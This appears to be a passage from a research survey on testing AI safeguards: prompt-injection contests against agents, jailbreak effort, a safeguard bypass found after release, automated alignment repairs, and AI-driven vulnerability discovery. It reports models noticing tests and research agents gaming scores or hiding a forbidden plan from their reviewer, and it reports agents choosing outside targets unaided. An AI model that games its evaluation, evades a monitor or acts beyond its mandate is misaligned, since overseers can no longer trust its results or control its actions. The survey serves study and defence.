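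However, a model may notice that it is being tested, which makes a clean audit weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model that the company released in June 2026. It reports significant rates of such awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

### When the judge is wrong

People can't read a million captions, so a classifier or another language model usually judges them. Suppose 1 caption in 10,000 reveals a file name, and the judge catches every leak but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless captions. Among a million captions, it flags the 100 real leaks and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. A tester who used the share of flagged captions as the failure rate would report about 1%, when the true rate is 0.01%.

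Anthropic found rates this low when it monitored Mythos 5.1, a later version. The model took certain unwanted actions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

A second judge helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it also flags 1% of harmless captions and reviews only what the first judge flagged, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 100 real leaks. But two language models with similar training will often misjudge the same caption, and then the second adds little. A larger share of flags are also real when the search finds pictures that cause leaks more often. If the pictures cause leaks 10% of the time, a million captions produce 100,000 leaks and 9,000 false alarms, so 92% of the flags are real.

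But the search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts any caption containing ".jpg" as a leak, pictures that produce such captions get high scores and the tester keeps them. After a few rounds, most of her top-scoring pictures may exploit the judge's mistake instead of the model's, so someone has to read a sample of their captions.

Missed failures are harder to check for. If the judge overlooks 10 of the 100 leaks, those 10 are among the about 990,000 captions it passed as harmless. A person reading those captions at random would have to read about 99,000, on average, to find one leak.

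When the forbidden behaviour is an action, ordinary code can do part of the judging. Dziemian and colleagues tested agents that handle email, write software or operate a web page. In most of their scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read, and a language model then scored the agent's reply to the user. Only the language model's score depended on a judgement about what counts as harm. The researchers set its pass mark at 7 out of 10 based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

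### Two contests against AI agents

In prize contests, a crowd of people searches for failures in place of the automated proposer. The two largest examples here concern prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides an agent's instructions. The attack is direct if the attacker talks to the agent himself, and indirect if he hides the text in something the agent will read for someone else, as the stranger did with his picture.

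*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the earlier contest, which Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants tried to make anonymous agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical record. AI systems judged each submission immediately, and experts from the UK and US government institutes settled appeals. Appeals probably corrected more submissions that were wrongly rejected than wrongly accepted, since participants had little reason to contest a success.

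Dziemian and colleagues report on its successor, which Gray Swan ran with many of the same partners. It allowed only indirect attacks. Success was also harder, because an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user a reply that showed no sign of it.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
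| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | about $40,000 |

Security may have changed even though the success rates are similar, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed. Even within one contest, the rate depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues also report an average of 12.7%, apparently because they count sessions, which can contain many attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

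A success rate of a few per cent gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. At 3.4% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with 97% probability. In the later contest, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success. Real attempts are not independent, since people repeat what works and some targets are harder than others, but every model in the 2025 contest still failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

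Many attacks also work on models they were not designed for. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour was enough to make a model break the rules for 20 to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour were enough for nearly all of them on most models. These were the best attacks from many participants, so the figures measure how vulnerable a model is to known attacks, but they are little guide to how well a beginner would do.

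In the later contest, the number of successes against each model rose in a nearly straight line with the number of attempts, whereas Böhme and Falk found that each additional bug in fuzzing took exponentially more work. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Böhme and Falk counted distinct bugs, while Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a hundred rewordings of one trick count as a hundred successes. They found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the number of distinct weaknesses is probably far below the 8,648 successes. The straight line does show that participants were not running out of wordings that worked.

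Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a contest with more of them might have produced higher rates. Several authors also work for companies whose models they tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it harder to favour one company but does not remove every bias.

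A smaller contest in 2026 tested a safeguard outside the model. Participants tried to persuade a bank's payment agent to send money to a recipient its policy did not allow, while a separate authorisation layer controlled what the agent could pay. *APort Vault* (2026) reports 4,371 attacks in 1,128 sessions. 853 of the attacks were at the hardest level, and nobody won its $5,000 prize. If the attacks had been independent, the rule of three would put the success rate at that level below about 0.35%, but they were not. A larger prize might also have drawn better attackers; Google paid four times as much for the V8 flaw found through SEC-bench Pro. Still, an authorisation layer has an advantage over training, because an attacker who fools the model must also get past the layer.

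### How long an expert needs

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail when testers adapt their attacks to them. Dziemian and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that easily bypassed defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. Some testers therefore measure how much work it takes to bypass a defence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about the misuse of biology. Against the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. Against the later one, the work took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The two techniques worked about equally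 well.

The fortyfold improvement is large, but it comes from comparing only two models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that some other recent systems could still be broken with simple, well-known techniques, and that the same model could be much easier to break on subjects other than biology. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also notes that a novice would take far longer than the experts did, but this is true only until an expert publishes the technique.

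Using data from the 2025 contest, the institute found almost no relation between a model's capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, meaning that test scores account for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

By 2026 testers were spending far longer on some safeguards. According to the technology blog XOOMAR, Anthropic said that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. In its system card, Anthropic concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The 1,000 hours can't be compared directly with the institute's 7, because they concern different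 subjects and combine the work of many people. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which developed the model.

### Repairing one example or a whole class

Suppose the tester finds a picture that makes the caption model fail, and the vendor trains the model to refuse the exact request in the picture. That picture stops working, but replacing a word in the request with a synonym may bring the failure back. The repair is incomplete in the same way as a software fix that rejects titles longer than 100 characters when the program has room for only 50. An engineer can read the program's code to see whether a fix covers every title that is too long, but the vendor can only test the model on requests that weren't used in the repair.

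Retraining has the best chance of covering a whole class of failures if the examples vary. Mazeika and colleagues built an automated attack into training, which kept producing new requests as the model learned to refuse the old ones. Their model was the most resistant at the time to GCG, a gradient-based attack. This was good evidence for the method, but weaker evidence of protection against other kinds of attack.

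A filter is a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful, leaving the main model unchanged. Developers can update a filter quickly, but where harmful requests are rare, most of the requests it blocks may be harmless, as with the caption judge. Filters also tend to cover particular subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found that a filter built for one kind of misuse could give much less protection against others.

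In monitoring, the developer searches records of past conversations for misuse, bans accounts, and uses what it learns to improve the filter or the next round of training. This can catch misuse spread across requests that each look innocent, but by then the user already has the answers.

These safeguards don't protect open-weight models very well. According to the institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse, and whoever runs the model can switch off the filter.

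### Automated repair of ten failures

Human researchers used to propose each retraining method, run the experiment and check for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including giving in to disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, stating known falsehoods under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy).

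Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see which of their methods had scored best and build on them, so the search for repairs was also guided by scores.

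The scoring rule discouraged narrow repairs. For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each was the share of the gap to 100% that the training had closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 7.5% on a third, the ordinary average is 42.5%, but the geometric mean is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.075)^(1/3) = 30%. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

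For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In audits with Petri, the repaired models did better on almost every failure, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. These results are the clearest evidence here that a repair can cover a whole class of failures if the developer measures the class in several different ways.

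The agents' repairs were also partial, closing only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on sycophancy with all the usual tools. A vendor who cut the caption model's leaks by a quarter would have made successful attacks rarer, but a stranger who can send more pictures would still get through.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after each result and the people could not. The agents' score is also the best of about 150. If chance moves each score by about 2 points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it is. The researchers acknowledge both problems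 and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the training hardware, compared with $150 for a researcher.

In a further trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score in Petri audits to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can help repair a stronger one, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the audits covered only the ten chosen failures.

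Agents that search for a high score sometimes cheat. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The paper reports none of these methods as successful. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

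In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could also contain honest but systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice, so that developers become confident in a repair that has failed. They are most concerned about tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks, which lowers the risk but does not help with failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

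### A bypass found after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with filters against misuse in cybersecurity, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Three days later the US government placed both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The programmer Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect when access ended, lost it at 6:59 that evening, Pacific time.

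The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. So a flaw in the safeguards found after release led to the suspension, although the two sides may have judged its seriousness very differently. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others with the report to check.

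The pre-release tests and the Amazon report are consistent, because a test that finds no universal jailbreak can still miss many narrow ones. The bug bounty had looked for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says that nobody had found one by 30 June. Anthropic classes the Amazon technique as minor because the technique opened only part of the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. Release also increases the amount of searching. If 100,000 people each used a new model for an hour on its first day, and 1 in 100 spent that hour trying to break it, they would match the bounty's 1,000 hours in one day.

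Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It gives no figure for variations on the technique. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, although Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, so users don't get an outright refusal. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

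The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, how many different tasks it works on, how easily he can turn it into an attack and how easily he can obtain it. If he gains nothing over existing tools, the overall score is zero regardless of the other criteria. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner can detect it.

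Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, but if several companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak as harmless. Anthropic also drafted the scale after the event, so a low score for the Amazon technique would not be an independent assessment.

Developers' reports of real misuse cannot yet show how well tests before release predict it. These reports describe the cases developers noticed, and usually omit how many other people tried and failed or succeeded undetected. Contests to attack models count every attempt, but their participants have permission, know their target and stop when the prize money runs out. To compare contest results with real misuse, a developer would have to record attempts after release as carefully as contests do, and sample ordinary conversations to estimate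 how many successful attacks its monitors miss.

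## Large searches of real software

A tool that finds nine out of ten planted flaws may still find few in real programs. Searches of released software test this directly. They cannot measure recall, but they show how many flaws a tool found, what share were real and, occasionally, how much the whole search cost.

### Continuous fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2021 it had reported 23,907 bugs, according to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite. A similar service, syzbot, runs syzkaller on the Linux kernel. It produced 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023, or four to five a day.

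False alarms are rare in both services, because each report starts from a failure in an actual run. But the totals include many bugs that are useless to an attacker. Maintainers fixed 71% of the bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz and 26% of those reported by syzbot within 90 days. These figures give only a lower limit on how many were real, since a maintainer may leave a genuine crash unfixed for years.

OSS-Fuzz projects have been fuzzed for years, so their remaining flaws should mostly be ones that fuzzers find hard. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models on about a thousand of these projects. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash for severity from 1 to 5. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 about 100 times and grade 3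 once. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, produced 595 crashes at the two lowest grades and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic did the grading itself, but the test is unusually informative because the paper includes the number of attempts and compares models on the same targets.

### Big Sleep and XBOW

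Google's AI agent Big Sleep reported its first zero-days in real software in 2024. By October 2026, Google's public tracker listed 87 reports, 82 of which maintainers had fixed. If maintainers fix only real flaws, Big Sleep's precision on these reports was at least 94%. Lbath and colleagues class the reports as curated, so this figure excludes any suspected flaws that the agent or its developers discarded before Google sent the reports.

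XBOW, a security company, sent far more reports from its agent through HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws. By June 2025 it had sent 1,060 reports. The organisations had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those, or about 638, to be genuine. Depending on how many of the 174 open reports prove genuine, the final share could be anywhere from 60% to 77%.

The organisations that received the reports made these judgements, which is better evidence than a developer's own opinion. But XBOW published the tally, so Lbath and colleagues grade it as developer-reported. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before sending them, so the 72% is the precision of the agent and its reviewers together, and the agent alone may have done worse.

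### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To stop a thousand copies from finding the same flaw, they gave each copy a different file to focus on. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the researchers started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of the model read each report and filtered out the trivial ones.

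The search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A computer receiving data can acknowledge ranges of bytes that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. The code checked the end of an acknowledged range but not its start. An attacker could choose a start about 2^31 bytes away, which made the subtraction used to compare positions overflow. OpenBSD then treated this start as lying both before the gap and after the last acknowledged byte. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed. A stranger could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers network connections.

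The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the relevant cost is that of the whole campaign, which was under $20,000 for a thousand runs. Those runs also produced "several dozen more findings". If that means 36 to 60, each finding cost on average at most about $330 to $540 in computing. Carlini and colleagues do not state how many of these findings people outside the company confirmed.

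A second campaign cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture, marking unowned parts with the number 65,535. A normal video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 of them. The last slice then has the number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats an unowned neighbouring part as belonging to that slice and writes outside the reserved memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues think turning it into a working attack would be hard. They mention several other important flaws but don't give a total, so the cost per finding is unknown.

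### The cost of checking

Computing is only part of the price. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, object to dividing the cost of a search by the number of candidates, since a candidate may be false. In their model,

cost per real flaw = (cost of search + cost of checking) / (candidates × share that are real).

Suppose the picture viewer's vendor spends $2,000 on a search that produces 100 candidates. If checking each one takes two hours at $100 an hour, checking them all costs $20,000. If half the candidates are real, each real flaw costs $22,000 / 50 = $440 to find. A sanitizer that checked the same candidates automatically would reduce this to about $40.

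This is one reason Anthropic concentrated on memory errors. Carlini and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer gave them no false positives on FFmpeg, and that all 112 bugs they had earlier reported to Firefox's developers were real. Searches for missing permission checks and other flaws that no sanitizer detects are unlikely to be as precise.

### Anthropic's figures of May 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a much larger search, in which Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical.

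Anthropic projected from this that the search had already uncovered nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873.

Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of these. The other 2,779 are an estimate that assumes reviewers would confirm the 4,450 unassessed, highly rated candidates at the same rate as those they had assessed.

If the 1,752 were a random sample, chance would shift the projection by only about 100 in either direction. But Carlini and colleagues said in April that they sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first. If they kept to that order, the remaining candidates may be less likely to be confirmed. If reviewers confirmed 40% of them, the total would be 1,094 + 1,780 = 2,874. On the other hand, the projection leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, some of which reviewers might rate higher. The 90.6% rate can't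 be applied to all 23,019 candidates, because the reviewers' sample contained only those with high ratings.

The model also overrated severity. Reviewers rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws (31%) below high. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases, and wrote that if this rate held, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high ones. For the findings the model rated highest, the rate was lower, at no more than 69% of the real flaws.

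Six outside security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few itself. Lbath and colleagues treat the result as independently confirmed. This is partly fair, but Anthropic hired the firms, and the firms judged whether a flaw was real, not whether its maintainer wanted to fix it.

Anthropic separately counts the vulnerabilities its partners found in their own software. About 50 partners had found more than ten thousand that were high or critical. Cloudflare, an internet company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. The partners made these assessments themselves, and most of the code is private. Epoch AI, a research organisation, adds that these findings don't necessarily show a great advance in the model's ability to detect flaws, because earlier models might also have found them. The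 comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects partly answers this objection, but only for crashes.

### The dashboard in November

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded an early version of the count in a mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare the counts from the two dates.

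| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real, according to reviewers | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Which findings the review figures cover | Mythos Preview's, if it rated them high or critical | All Claude models' findings, at every severity |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |

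The 90.6% and 94.2% figures cover different sets of findings, so the rise does not show that the models became more precise. By November, reviewers had still looked at only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if it duplicates a known flaw or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. So 94.2% is the share of real flaws, and the share that are also new and worth repairing must be lower. Anthropic calls the number of patches, 629 by November, a more reliable measure of impact, though one that lags behind discovery. Anthropic's count of reports fell between October and November after the company noticed that many duplicated its own findings.

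In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined the ledger's public entries in June for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He found several flaws for which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. He also criticised Anthropic for publishing severity ratings without the measurements behind them, so outsiders cannot work out why the model's ratings were too high.

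For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the report's text, before it releases the full report. Once the report is out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed, but this does not confirm that the flaw is real.

### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Firefox's developers confirmed and fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found, all in version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

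Mozilla had tried earlier language models, including GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer agents could write and run tests. After fixing a first batch of flaws that Anthropic sent in February 2026, Mozilla built a search system on its fuzzing infrastructure and tried it with Claude Opus 4.6. Many virtual machines ran in parallel, each looking for bugs in one file. Mozilla could then switch to Mythos Preview without rebuilding the system.

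Some of the flaws had gone undetected through many years of fuzzing. One arose when a web page had a table with more than 65,535 rows and a special setting for how far a cell extends, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Another, which was 20 years old, came from a function that could call itself while still using an internal table, so the inner call freed memory that the outer call then read.

Mozilla's developers generally give a flaw a high rating based on the symptoms of a crash, such as AddressSanitizer reporting the use of freed memory. They assume that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort, and rarely build an exploit to check. This policy keeps them from dismissing a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves more time to find others. A high rating therefore does not mean that an attacker can take over the browser. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with restricted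 powers, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to do serious damage. Mythos Preview's search for ways out of the sandbox could start from the assumption that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in a single release, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, another third came from other models, and the rest came from fuzzing and similar methods. Mythos Preview therefore found roughly 308 of the bugs fixed that month, and the older methods found about 37. This shows how many bugs the older methods had missed, but it isn't a fair comparison, because fuzzers had already had years to find the bugs they are suited to finding.

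Anthropic says that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and large improvements in how it used them, and does not separate the two effects. It also doesn't state what the campaign cost.

Even the number of flaws depends on whether one counts bugs or CVE records. Mozilla groups bugs it finds itself under shared CVE records, and three records in Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs from all its internal searches.

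### What agents have done unaided

To compare such results, Lbath and colleagues mapped what AI systems had demonstrated on real software by 7 November 2026. They rate autonomy from A0 to A5 by the work left to people. At A3, the agent runs the whole task, but someone prepares each target or helps the agent when it gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without help, although people may check the result afterwards. At A5, it also chooses its own targets.

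They rate correctness separately, by precision. A system is "capable" if most of its results hold up and "expert" if they hold up as often as an expert's. Where nobody has published an expert's rate, the threshold for "expert" is about nine in ten. The highest rating requires expert-level precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

| Task | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight models |
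|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unaided, expert on heavily examined code | Unaided, expert | Unaided, expert |
| Confirming flaws | Unaided, expert on heavily examined code | Unaided, expert | Unaided, expert |
| Writing patches | Unaided, expert | Unaided, capable | Carries out steps that people specify, expert |
| Checking patches | Unaided, expert | Unaided, capable | Needs people to prepare targets or help when stuck, capable |

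The first two rows have the strongest evidence. Mythos Preview reached its rating in May 2026 based on the 90.6% figure, which outside firms mostly confirmed. For publicly available systems, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. For open-weight models, researchers said in October that 94.5% of the reports from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro were true. Others can check the details of that result, but it covers only one codebase. The evidence on patches is weaker, and the evidence on checking them comes mostly from developers' own reports.

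Only developers' internal systems have reached A5. The first case was the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents chose outside targets without human direction and found previously unknown flaws in them. Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR confirmed the incident.

Most of the 2024 systems on the map carried out individual steps that people had designed. XBOW's agent was the first to reach A4 at capable precision, in June 2025, and a system for Android apps reached A4 at expert precision that August. Excluding XBOW's result, which is self-reported, moves the first A4 date to August and barely affects the conclusion.

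AI agents did much of the work on the map, collecting more than 50,000 sources and scoring the evidence. Two of the researchers then reviewed every step. On their first comparison, the researchers agreed with the agents' autonomy level in only 10 of 16 cases. After they clarified their scoring rules and had the agents rescore everything, they agreed in 15 of 16. This suggests that the scoring is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the rules are right.

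Each entry also records the best result any system has achieved, and an ordinary user may do much worse. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the reports the project received in 2025, whereas the developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, have confirmed 97%.

### What a field search leaves out

Precision can make a tool that reports few flaws look better than one that finds many more. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. One agent reports ten and is right about nine, while another reports 500 and is right about 300. The first would rate as expert on the map and the second only as capable, although the second found 33 times as many flaws. The second agent's recall is 30%, compared with 0.9% for the first, but recall can't be calculated for a real program because the total number of flaws is unknown.

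Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in the viewer, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second search has found 60% of the first one's flaws. If it also finds 60% of all flaws, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two searches found 38 different flaws between them, so 12 are still unknown. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if they use similar models.

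The choice of targets also affects the yield. Anthropic's agents started with the files most likely to contain bugs, and Mozilla used human judgement and automated signals to direct its agents to particular files and functions. A campaign that moves on to less promising code will probably find fewer bugs per dollar, so the results on OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox can't simply be scaled up to all software.

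Failed searches seldom appear in these reports, although they can be informative. When Mozilla's developers read their agents' logs, they saw many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years. All of these attempts failed because Mozilla had since redesigned the browser to close off the whole route. Without the logs, nobody could have told whether the agents had tried it. Lbath and colleagues ask anyone who searches with AI to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from.

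## From report to installed fix

Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers by November 2026, but only 629 of them had led to a patch. A flaw stays open until someone has checked the report and written, released and installed a fix, and people still do most of that work.

### Reports fixed, by route

Lbath and colleagues compared eight programmes by the share of reports that led to a fix, and grouped them by how the finder reaches the code's owner. Curated programmes send a few selected reports, while bulk programmes send a thousand or more to outside maintainers. Project Zero is a Google research team that looks for zero-days, and Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet.

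| Programme | Route | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Fixes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% | to February 2022 |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% | to October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% | to February 2026 |
| syzbot | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | within 90 days |
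| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | to November 2026 |
| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | to June 2025 |

Maintainers may fix a larger share of reports when finders choose them carefully, but other differences between the programmes, such as the age of their reports, could produce the same pattern. Big Sleep has reported flaws since 2024, so maintainers have had up to two years to fix them. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026, so at least 3,491 of its 5,087 reports were less than six months old in November. Even if maintainers eventually fix nine reports in ten, a programme that sent most of its reports recently will show a low share fixed.

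The programmes also differ in the share of their reports that are valid. Organisations had judged about 638 of XBOW's reports genuine, and the 130 fixes are 20% of those and 12% of all its reports. Invalid reports explain much less of the low fix rate for Anthropic's reviewed findings, which was 25%, because reviewers judged about 94% of the findings they assessed to be real. Invalid reports may partly explain why the rate was only 5% for the reports Anthropic sent directly, since no outside firm had checked those.

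The choice of targets also matters. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both start from an actual crash, and Lbath and colleagues counted fixes within 90 days for both, so the reports' age and validity explain little of the gap between their fix rates, 71% and 26%. But syzbot tests only the Linux kernel, where many failures depend on timing and are hard to reproduce, while OSS-Fuzz covers projects of all kinds.

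For these reasons, Lbath and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the reporting route alone. To isolate its effect, a finder would have to report comparable flaws to comparable projects through randomly chosen routes and count the fixes after the same number of days. Low fix rates do predate AI-driven discovery, since syzbot's reports date from 2019 to 2023.

Owners who search their own code need no outside report, and they have released many more fixes. Mozilla, for example, released 423 security fixes in April 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly release. These totals omit flaws that the owners found but did not fix, so they can't be used to calculate the share of flaws fixed and compare it with the other shares.

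### A steady median and a growing backlog

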